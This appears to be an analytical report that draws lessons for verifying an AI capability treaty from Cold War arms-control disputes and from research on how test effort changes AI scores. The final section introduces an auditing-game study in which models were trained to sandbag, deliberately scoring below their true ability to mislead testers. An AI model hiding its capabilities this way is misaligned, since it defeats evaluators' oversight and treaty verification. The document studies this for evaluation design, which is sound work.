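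The Americans had the better argument on the text of the INF Treaty, because a launcher was banned only if it was for ground-launched cruise missiles. But the Congressional Research Service describes the treaty's definitions as "somewhat circular". A missile counts as ground-launched if it has flown from a ground launcher, and a launcher counts as a ground launcher if it has fired such a missile. Russia could observe a launcher in Romania by satellite but could not check its software that way. The Congressional Research Service also expected Russia to be hard to convince, partly because the treaty did not require visible differences between similar systems with different purposes.

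The American and Russian governments each judged the other's weapon by what it could do and their own by what it had done. The Americans argued from the range that the 9M729 could reach, while the Russians pointed to a flight of less than 480 km. The Russians also worried about the missiles that the Mk-41 might launch, and the Americans stressed that it had never launched them. Both governments would probably argue the same way over an AI treaty, especially if it defined capability vaguely.

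### Testing "in an ABM mode"

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's defences against the other's long-range nuclear missiles. To keep either side from getting around this limit by turning its air defences into missile defences, the treaty restricted those systems too. Article VI, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), combined two standards in a single clause. Each side agreed not to give other systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and "not to test them in an ABM mode". The first standard covered abilities that a system had never shown, while the second covered what happened in tests.

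The treaty did not define "ABM mode". The American delegation had given its own interpretation that April, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). An interceptor would count as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it flew against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile, or rose to a height where air defences would have no targets. A radar would count if it tracked such a target re-entering the atmosphere, unless the radar was used for range safety or measurement. The other side might observe any of these events.

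The two governments agreed on a definition in 1978 but kept it secret. It was still classified in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The Pentagon also had a rough guide from its research director, John Foster, who had told the Senate in 1972 that ordinary air-defence tests should involve targets no faster than 2 km per second and interceptions no higher than 40 km. Tests beyond those figures triggered a closer review but were not automatically violations.

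Because the definition was secret, outsiders could not judge accusations. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a partisan American paper, charged that the Soviet Union had repeatedly tested air-defence missiles in an ABM mode at heights above 100,000 feet (about 30 km). A test just above that height would have been within Foster's limit. If governments kept the Agreed Tasks in an AI treaty secret to stop developers from training on them, they would risk similar accusations that outsiders could not judge.

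The definition became more urgent in the 1990s, when the United States wanted defences against shorter-range missiles like the Scuds that Iraq had fired in 1991. The old agreements had treated one Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km as strategic. By that standard, the treaty would have covered a defence against China's CSS-2 missile, which had a range of 3,500 km, even if that defence was of little use against modern intercontinental missiles.

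The United States proposed to count a system as an ABM defence only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. The CSS-2 reportedly reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles at least 7 km per second. Russia rejected "demonstrated capability" as the criterion because it feared that American systems could stop its missiles even without being tested for that purpose. It wanted to set the threshold at a target speed of 3 km per second and to limit interceptor speeds as well. Russia's proposal would have allowed the US Army's planned interceptor, which reportedly flew at about 2.8 km per second, but ruled out two of the Navy's options.

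A 1995 House bill would have written the American version of the demonstrated standard into US law while negotiations were still going on. It would have exempted any system that had not been through a "qualifying" flight test, meaning one against a target faster than 5 km per second or with a range above 3,500 km. The bill's final version let the talks continue.

The compromise came in September 1997, after nearly four years of talks. It appears in the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), from the body that handled disputes under the treaty. A defence would count as having no forbidden capability if, in its tests,

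- the interceptor never exceeded 3 km per second,
- the target never exceeded 5 km per second, and
- the target's range did not exceed 3,500 km.

By using the word "deemed", the parties agreed to treat such a system as incapable, whatever it might really have been able to do. A second statement applied the same limits on targets to faster interceptors, but without that guarantee. Each government would judge for itself whether its own faster systems complied, although the two sides agreed to exchange data on them and give notice of tests. The two governments therefore had a clear rule only for the slower systems, which worried Russia less. The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

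These figures limited how demanding a test could be. Such a limit restrains missile defence because a commander can't count on a system in war without having seen it hit a fast warhead. A similar cap on the difficulty of AI tests would restrain a developer much less, because anyone with the weights could try the forbidden tasks in private, at little cost, and find out whether the model was reliable.

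### One test counted for the whole type

SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the US Senate never ratified, covered missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. An observer cannot see from outside how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the negotiators counted by type. Under Article II (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1979), a missile type that had flown with two or more such warheads counted as a multiple-warhead type, even if it had also flown with one. If one launcher had fired a missile of that kind, nearly all launchers of the same type counted as multiple-warhead launchers.

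Under this rule, inspectors did not need to open any missile. One observed flight determined how every missile of that type was counted, and satellites could count the launchers. This led to some overcounting, since a missile that actually carried a single warhead counted as if it carried several. The rule could also lead to undercounting. In May 1979, American officials counted the Trident C-4 as carrying seven warheads because that was the most it had released in a test, although it was designed to carry eight.

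SALT II set a range threshold of 600 km for cruise missiles on aircraft and applied it to both the range shown in flight and the maximum range the missile was capable of. One flight beyond 600 km proved that a missile was over the threshold, but shorter flights did not prove that it was under, because it might be able to fly farther before its fuel ran out. An AI treaty that counted recorded runs and also made the agreed test compulsory would work in much the same way.

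Counting by type would in some ways be easier for AI than for missiles. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a result for one copy applies to all of them under the same conditions. But it is hard to decide when further training has produced a new model. A state might retrain a model slightly and rename it so that earlier test results no longer count against it.

A type rule can also cover far more than the parties expect. In 2025 Russia pointed out that the United States had fired a new missile beyond 499 km from HIMARS, a widely used truck-mounted rocket launcher. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports Russia's argument that this would have brought every HIMARS launcher under the INF ban if the treaty had still been in force. AI's closest equivalent to a launcher is a scaffold, and most scaffolds are general-purpose software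 with many harmless uses. Restricting a scaffold everywhere because it once helped a model exceed a limit would make little sense.

### What an observer could see from outside

These rules depended on flights that foreign instruments could track. A missile leaves from a known site, travels a long way through the sky and often sends out radio signals in flight. Article XII of the ABM Treaty banned both interference with the other side's instruments and deliberate concealment that would keep that side from checking compliance.

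Negotiators sometimes required a weapon's owner to change its appearance when its abilities were hard to see. SALT II exempted an aircraft of a heavy-bomber type from the count if it had visible features showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft such features within six months of the treaty taking effect. An AI developer could not visibly mark a weakened model in this way, because the model would run on the same chips, in the same building, as a stronger one.

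Unlike a missile flight, a capability test on a private computer can hardly be detected from outside. The data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, but it also does so when serving ordinary customers, and a run of 100 tasks can be a tiny part of its work. Someone watching the building continuously might learn that the machines were busy, but not which model was running or what task it had.

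Outsiders can see some results. A company may publish a score or release a model that foreigners can test, and a model that breaks into someone else's network may leave traces there. But a government that wanted to hide a capability could keep the model inside its laboratories and test it on copies of real systems. Under a demonstrated standard, its rival would have to trust the test log or obtain it through spies.

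A government relying on stolen evidence would face the same problem the United States faced over the 9M729 missile. To convince others, it would have to show its evidence, which could expose an informant or its access to the other side's computers. Even with radar and other sensors, the United States did not get all its NATO allies to agree to a firm public finding until December 2018. A government alleging a violation of an AI agreement might have only a leaked log file, which the other government could call a forgery.

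## Treaties that relied on agreed test conditions or estimates

Some agreements limited what a weapon or factory could do, even if its owner had never demonstrated that capability. Someone had to set the conditions for a test or calculate an estimate, and the side that had not produced the figure had to decide whether to believe it. These agreements are closer to the elicitable and possibility standards than most of the missile rules were.

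### The rated output of a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare and close the plants that made them. Under Article II, a facility that can make less than one tonne a year of the chemicals concerned does not count as a chemical weapons production facility. Governments that destroy such facilities must report each year how much capacity they have eliminated.

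Article II defines production capacity as the quantity of a specific chemical that a plant could make in a year using its current process or, if it has not started up, its planned process. This figure is the plant's nameplate capacity, its output "under conditions optimized for maximum quantity", as demonstrated by one or more test runs. If no nameplate capacity is available, the figure is the design capacity, which is the theoretically calculated output.

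This comes close to an elicitable standard. A plant that has only ever run at a tenth of its speed still counts at full speed, so its owner gains nothing by running it slowly. An AI version would have similar parts:

| Chemical Weapons Convention | Elicitable AI standard |
|---|---|
| A specific chemical | The Agreed Tasks |
| The process the plant uses or plans to use | The model, with the permitted scaffold and tools |
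| Conditions optimised for maximum quantity | The best elicitation that fits the budget |
| One or more test runs | The agreed test |
| Calculated design capacity as a fallback | No reliable equivalent |
| One tonne a year | The score limit, such as 50% |

The drafters tied capacity to the process in use, which excluded whatever the plant might make after engineers rebuilt it around a better process. An AI treaty would need a similar exclusion for training that adds a new ability. The word "optimized" also works better for chemistry than it would for AI. Engineers can tell when a plant is near its maximum because a reactor holds only so much and a reaction takes a certain time, but people testing a model have no comparable way to tell how close it is to its maximum.

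The definition does not specify who must conduct the test runs. A nameplate figure usually comes from a plant's builder or owner, so other countries may well be accepting the inspected side's own number. This is fairly safe if inspectors can compare the number with the size of the equipment. The number also matters less than an AI score would, because whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon under the convention depends on what its owner intends to do with it and on whether the type and quantity fit that purpose.

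### Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile

Iraq had to accept a measurement that it disputed. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned it from having missiles with a range above 150 km. In early 2003, UN inspectors had to decide whether the Al Samoud 2, a new liquid-fuelled missile, broke that limit.

Iraq itself had declared that several test flights exceeded the range limit, according to UNMOVIC (2003), the UN's inspection commission. *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* reports that Hans Blix, the head of the commission, told diplomats that 13 of 40 tests had exceeded it. Under a demonstrated standard, the first of those 13 flights would have been enough to establish a violation.

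The Global Policy Forum recounts that Iraqi officials objected that the test missiles were too light and would fly less far with their full warheads and guidance systems. Aaron Karp, an American missile expert, thought they "have a point", and Mizin, a Russian former inspector, agreed that range is hard to determine because it depends on the payload and the flight path. A state whose AI model fails an agreed test could similarly object that the testers used a scaffold no real user would have, and that the model can do far less in its ordinary product.

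Blix consulted a panel of outside experts. In *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*, Blix (2003) told the Iraqi government that China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States had nominated its members. A Russian nominee could not attend. The panel had results from four separate computer simulations that experts from four countries had run on Iraq's declared data. It concluded unanimously that both declared versions of the missile could exceed 150 km, and Blix considered further tests unnecessary.

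The panel would not rule on a second missile, the Al Fatah, until Iraq had clarified its data. This caution probably made the other finding more credible. It also shows how much such a calculation depends on the inspected state's declarations, although outsiders can check a rocket's declared weight or engine thrust against the hardware.

The inspectors also had a much simpler rule. In 1994 they told Iraq not to build the missile more than 600 mm wide because, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, they judged that Iraq could not fit a nuclear warhead on anything narrower. The Al Samoud 2 was 760 mm wide. Width is only a rough guide to what a missile can do, but anyone can check it with a tape measure.

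Blix ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March, along with their warheads, engines, production equipment and software. UNMOVIC supervised the work, which was still unfinished on 17 March. The United States and its allies invaded a few days later.

Iraq gave in because it had lost one war and faced another. Nobody could force the United States or China to accept an expert panel in that way. The Chinese and American nominees agreed on the answer, which is mildly encouraging, but the panel was not judging either government's own weapons.

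### The Backfire bomber

During the SALT II negotiations, the United States questioned the range of the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to cap each side at 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. If the Backfire was a heavy bomber, each one would count toward the Soviet limit.

Croker (1980), in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, used official interviews and records to trace the dispute over the bomber. An early American analysis credited the aircraft with a maximum range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles (roughly 8,800 to 9,600 km), but the first version fell short of its design. By 1975 the American agencies agreed that a Backfire could probably just reach the United States without refuelling if it flew high, made a one-way trip and landed in a third country. However, the Central Intelligence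 Agency's estimate of its range was substantially lower than the Defense Intelligence Agency's, and several years of studies by aircraft companies, military laboratories and allied governments did not resolve the difference.

A precise measurement might not have helped much, because the result depended on the assumed mission. Refuelling in the air would have extended the aircraft's range, but Washington left it out of its first estimates to keep its own large tanker fleet out of the talks. The Pentagon also thought Soviet engineers could upgrade the aircraft fairly quickly by adding fuel tanks. Under a possibility standard, both refuelling and the added tanks would have counted.

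American officials also disagreed about whether ability was the right test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count the Backfire because it could reach the United States. Other agencies pointed out that the Soviet Union was assigning it to naval units and forces facing Europe, and that it would make a poor intercontinental bomber. The Pentagon's arms-control staff called it "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber".

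Judging aircraft by what they could reach was risky for the United States too. Soviet negotiators had long wanted "strategic" to cover any weapon able to strike the other side's homeland, which would have included American aircraft based in Europe and Asia. Several American officials feared that counting the Backfire would reopen that question and that the United States would lose more than it gained. An AI possibility standard might lose support in the same way once each government listed which of its own models the standard would cover.

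President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, settled the matter outside the treaty at their Vienna summit in June 1979. Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that, according to Croker, said the Soviet Union did not intend to give the Backfire an intercontinental capability and would not increase its production rate. Carter asked him to confirm that the rate was 30 a year. The Soviet foreign minister refused to answer, and the two sides argued into the next day before Brezhnev gave the number. The official record (Federation of American Scientists copy, 1979) includes his confirmation and Carter's reply that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

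American intelligence could hope to check the production figure by watching factories and airfields. The promise about range was much weaker. Carter said that any significant improvement in range or payload would be inconsistent with it, and the Soviets replied that the American interpretation did not bind them. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, had earlier doubted whether anyone could verify a ban on such improvements, but he was more confident that the United States would notice if Backfires began working with tanker aircraft.

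Neither government ever accepted the other's view of what the aircraft could do, but they found a way to stop arguing about it. That may be the realistic outcome when two rivals dispute what a system can do. Governments could try the same with a disputed AI model by limiting its use, for example how many copies a state runs or which networks it connects them to. Checking would be harder, though, because a state can copy a model's weights in minutes, while a factory needs months to build a thirty-first bomber.

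### Estimating the size of an explosion from abroad

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 led to a much longer dispute about measurement. From 31 March 1976, it banned American and Soviet underground nuclear weapon tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty limited only the tests, and both countries kept far more powerful weapons. How the two sides learned to measure each other's tests is therefore a more useful lesson for AI than the threshold itself.

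Science had little influence on the choice of threshold. *The politics of verification* recounts that the American arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, the secretary of defence insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three levels, and 150 was probably chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. The two sides also agreed to wait almost two years before the limit took effect. American laboratories used the time to test designs at two to seven times the threshold, and they assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. A long delay before an AI treaty took effect would invite a similar rush.

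A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to individual "peaceful" explosions, which the Soviet Union used for work such as digging canals. Without it, either side could have called a large weapon test a construction project. The INF Treaty's exemption for test launchers shows the risk of making a limit depend on the purpose of a test.

Both governments meant to rely mainly on seismology. An explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air, and stations around the world record them. Analysts first calculate a magnitude at each station and take the average:

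magnitude = log(largest amplitude ÷ wave period) + a correction for distance

They then turn the magnitude M into a yield q, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

M = A + B log q + bias

A and B are constants estimated from past tests. The bias term corrects for differences in geology. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the wave, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks bigger from abroad than an equal one in Nevada. American analysts had fitted their formula to explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, where the rock has similar properties, so without a correction they would overestimate the yields of Soviet tests.

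They had good warning of this in 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Rearranging the formula shows why the correction matters so much:

q = 10^((M − A − bias) ÷ B)

The bias is in the exponent, so a small error in it produces a large error in the estimated yield. The American values of A and B were classified, but suppose B is 0.8 and the true bias is 0.4. With no correction, analysts would estimate a 150-kiloton explosion at about 474 kilotons. If they corrected for only half the bias, they would estimate it at about 267 kilotons.

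When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed to be lowered. It recommended lowering them by about half as much as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The government did roughly that, and as a result legal tests near the limit looked like violations.

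From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Some who made the charge put the Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes (1987) concluded that analysts had generally overestimated Soviet yields. Even with the best available correction, the estimates for a few tests exceeded the limit, but no more than random error would produce if the Soviet Union was complying.

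Some of the accusers also misread that random error. American estimates at the time had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The chance that a 300-kiloton explosion, twice the legal limit, would measure 150 or less was under one in forty, yet a Pentagon witness suggested to Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 could well have been 300. A country that cheated had no way to ensure such a low measurement, and the same explosion was just as likely to measure more than 600.

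Combining several kinds of seismic wave would have narrowed the range. If each method has an uncertainty factor K and its errors are independent, the factor for Z methods together is

F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. But using more methods reduces only random error. A wrong geological correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, however many times analysts measure. Similarly, an AI testing team that has tuned its scaffolds and prompts on its own country's models may misjudge foreign ones, and repeating the test would not reveal the error.

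The United States could improve its estimates of Soviet test yields by measuring explosions of known size at the Soviet site. The 1974 treaty required the two sides to exchange the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have made its measurements more accurate. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988.

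### Measuring each other's explosions

President Reagan preferred CORRTEX, a system developed by American scientists that uses an electrical cable in a second hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts work out the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration argued that this method was more direct than seismology and would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or about 30%.

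CORRTEX also depended on conditions that the testing country controlled. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance from the bomb to the cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also varied with the stretch of the recording that analysts chose. For a 62-kiloton American test called Piledriver, one stretch gave an average of 110 kilotons and a slightly shorter one gave 60. The analysts knew which to choose from experience with similar explosions in similar rock. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the method would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

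The two governments agreed to try the methods out together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each side set off one explosion and let the other measure it on site. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the purpose was to compare ways of measuring yield so that negotiators could agree on a verification protocol for the treaty. The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

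Each country brought its own hydrodynamic equipment, which tracks the shock wave through the rock. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows American airmen loading 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX gear for the flight to Kazakhstan. American scientists also brought back rock cores from the Soviet site. One of them told the Los Angeles Times that they had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million and was carried out only for the demonstration.

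The result in Nevada was embarrassing for the Americans. CORRTEX reportedly measured their own explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had put it at 140 kilotons, the planned size. American officials had dismissed this kind of method. If 140 kilotons was right, CORRTEX was 11% to 16% too high, well within its stated accuracy. The chief American negotiator said the test was clearly below the threshold and neither side had a problem with it.

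He was probably right, and his reaction was sensible. If a country tests exactly at a limit, about half of unbiased measurements will come out above it. The two governments had already allowed for this in a statement of understanding, which excused one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. An AI standard with a limit of 50% would need a similar allowance for chance. But applying such an allowance to a rival takes some trust. Washington excused a reading of 155 in Nevada after years of treating high estimates of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

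Outsiders could not check the whole experiment, because the American government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion, even though the Soviets had reportedly given permission. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests at Semipalatinsk, and Ringdal (1989), in *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions*, compared them with recordings from Norway. *The politics of verification* reports that for four recent explosions, estimates from one type of wave recorded in Norway matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The Americans claimed the same accuracy for CORRTEX, but the Norwegian estimates came from a station in another country. Four explosions are a small sample, and the yields came from the Soviet side, but the match supports the seismologists.

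### The rules that followed

The 1990 protocol gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests with its own instruments. According to the copy held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, it allowed shock-wave and seismic measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspection of the rock and the test hole for any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. The country conducting a test had to announce it at least 200 days ahead.

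Much of the protocol describes what a standard test looks like. In a vertical shaft, for example, the container holding the bomb could be at most 12 metres long and three metres wide, and the measuring hole had to run about 11 metres from the main one. A country could use a different arrangement, but if the test was above 50 kilotons, the other side could demand a reference test, a second explosion in the standard arrangement, and use it to calibrate its estimate of the first. An AI treaty could similarly let a developer use an unusual scaffold as long as the model also runs under the standard one.

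The protocol also protected the country conducting the test, which kept exclusive control of the explosion and did not have to wait if the visitors' equipment broke down. That country also received copies of the survey data the visitors collected in the holes. To keep its methods calibrated, each side could measure at least two of the other's largest tests annually for the first five years, even if all of the other's tests were below 50 kilotons.

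The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment for the ratification. The experiment surely helped, because the teams had rehearsed the procedures and seen each other's sites. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

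*The politics of verification* is more sceptical, arguing that the Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX partly because it could not be used to police a complete test ban, since it requires advance access to the site of an announced explosion. Years of work on the method would therefore delay the question of a complete ban. Christopher Paine, one of the article's two authors, was not a neutral observer, because he worked for an environmental group that had run its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But a former Pentagon official, writing soon after he left office in 1988, gave the same explanation. In an AI negotiation, a government might likewise insist on a test because it suits a limit that the government is willing to accept.

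The United States and the Soviet Union could each measure the same explosion under conditions both had approved, so neither ever had to accept a yield that only the other had measured. This works for explosions because each has one true yield, which the testing country can also measure from the radioactive debris. When two teams get different scores from the same AI model, both may be right about what their own methods achieved. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on the agreed test conditions, and a team that knew the model better would still have an advantage.

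Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology. The yield dispute largely fits that view, because negotiators knew in 1974 which data would settle the geological question but agreed to exchange the data only after ratification, which took another 16 years. AI negotiators could arrange joint tests on older, less sensitive models before either legislature votes, so that lawmakers would at least know how far the two sides' measurements differ.

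## Experiments on effort and concealment in AI testing

Under an elicitable standard, the verdict on an AI model depends partly on how hard the testers try. Researchers have measured the effect of this effort by testing the same model under different conditions. Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed the early evidence in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For techniques such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, they estimated how much extra computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computing, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

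The models in that review are long out of date. Most newer experiments vary how much computing a model uses while working on a task, because recent models can make good use of far more computing than older ones could.

### How scores rise with computing

Testers usually count this computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has run large experiments on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text.

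AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI, found a similar pattern on its own tasks.

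In AISI's example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles. If that trend continued, the model would reach 50% at about 660 million tokens, 13 times the largest budget. The curve might flatten first, and testers could only find out by running longer attempts. A government could easily afford these, since attempts under the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average.

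AISI also expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the longest task in the set as 12 hours. Still, an increase makes sense, since an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may well be the ones that matter most for a treaty.

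*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI through five tests outside cybersecurity, with the same scaffold throughout and ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right. The gains below are averages, in percentage points, from the top of the usual budget to the largest budget tried.

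| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain | Had the curve flattened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | No |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly for the oldest models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For most models |
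| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Yes, within the usual budget |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve tasks. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large, since AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's hacking data and found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks.

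A model's score can rise sharply with one kind of effort even when another kind barely changes it. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten shorter attempts and counted a success on any of them, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On a pass-or-fail version of HealthBench, it rose from 50.1% to 78.4%, although giving a single attempt more tokens had hardly helped. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

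Feedback also increased the gain from resubmitting answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking tasks but less so for questions about pathogens.

Fine-tuning can help where extra attempts do little. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a set of hacking tasks. The model scored 2.0% on the first attempt and 3.0% with two attempts. After fine-tuning, it scored 7.7% and 9.6%, and it stayed ahead of the original version with up to five attempts. The model is weak and these scores are low, but a test that allowed five attempts and no fine-tuning would have understated what it could do.

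*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no gain for the models analysed. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, yet its success rate barely rose as the budget grew. It seems to have been repeating itself without making progress, though a rival government might still cite the unfinished attempts to demand a bigger budget.

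The effect of spending on scores also depends on the type of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs and worked out what each would have scored if the testers had stopped it earlier. Scores on Cybench rose with spending, but on a test of defensive security work, spending more did not meaningfully improve scores. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on the defensive test at a lower cost than some weaker runs.

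### What this means for a treaty budget

These results suggest that a single token budget for all the Agreed Tasks would be a bad idea. Ten million tokens is far more than a model can use for HealthBench questions and may be far too little for an attack on a large network. A treaty would do better to set a budget for each type of task, along with the number of attempts and the feedback that the model receives. Negotiators could not just copy existing practice, because researchers often don't report these details. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the testers had switched the reasoning on.

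Drafters could also write a stopping rule instead of a number, requiring testers to keep doubling the token budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling, it rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, the last doubling adds less than about 0.3 points. AISI is working on a similar rule, which it calls a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether extra computing stops improving results on harder tasks.

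Under such a rule, the hacking tests might not have ended, since every model was still improving at the cap, so the treaty would also need a maximum budget. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost first falls as the budget grows, then rises as models waste tokens on runs that are going to fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success might be sensible for modelling a criminal gang, but a government determined to break into a particular network would spend more.

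Any limit on testing effort will leave some ability unmeasured. Google DeepMind acknowledged in April 2025 that there is no clear boundary on how much elicitation to do. AISI caps its own long-running measurements at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable over time, and says that this understates what models can do. Two rival governments could accept the same tradeoff, because a treaty test has to treat both countries' models alike, even if it doesn't measure the full ability of either country's models.

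The governments could then compensate by setting the trigger lower. In AISI's example, where each doubling of tokens adds about 5.4 points, a model that would score 50% with 50 million tokens scores about 27% with 2.5 million. To catch that model with the 2.5-million-token test, the governments would need to set the trigger at 27%. They can estimate this adjustment from past curves of score against tokens, unlike a margin for untried methods.

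The margin would need regular revision, however. Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a test with a fixed budget misses more of their ability each year. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a treaty kept the smaller budget, its tests would understate the rate of progress.

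Testers would also have to repeat the test when a developer continues training a model. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both released under that name, and the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

Long runs are useful to inspectors because, as *Beyond Success Rate* demonstrates, a single complete record can yield a score at every smaller budget. Two governments that disagreed about the right budget could therefore run the longest test either wanted and see how much the choice of budget changed the score, as long as the model hadn't paced itself to fit the larger budget.

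### A contest between hiders and testers

All of these experiments assumed that the model was trying. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained to hide their ability. Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately scored below their true ability. The blue team had to work out which ones did so and on which tasks, while a referee enforced the rules.

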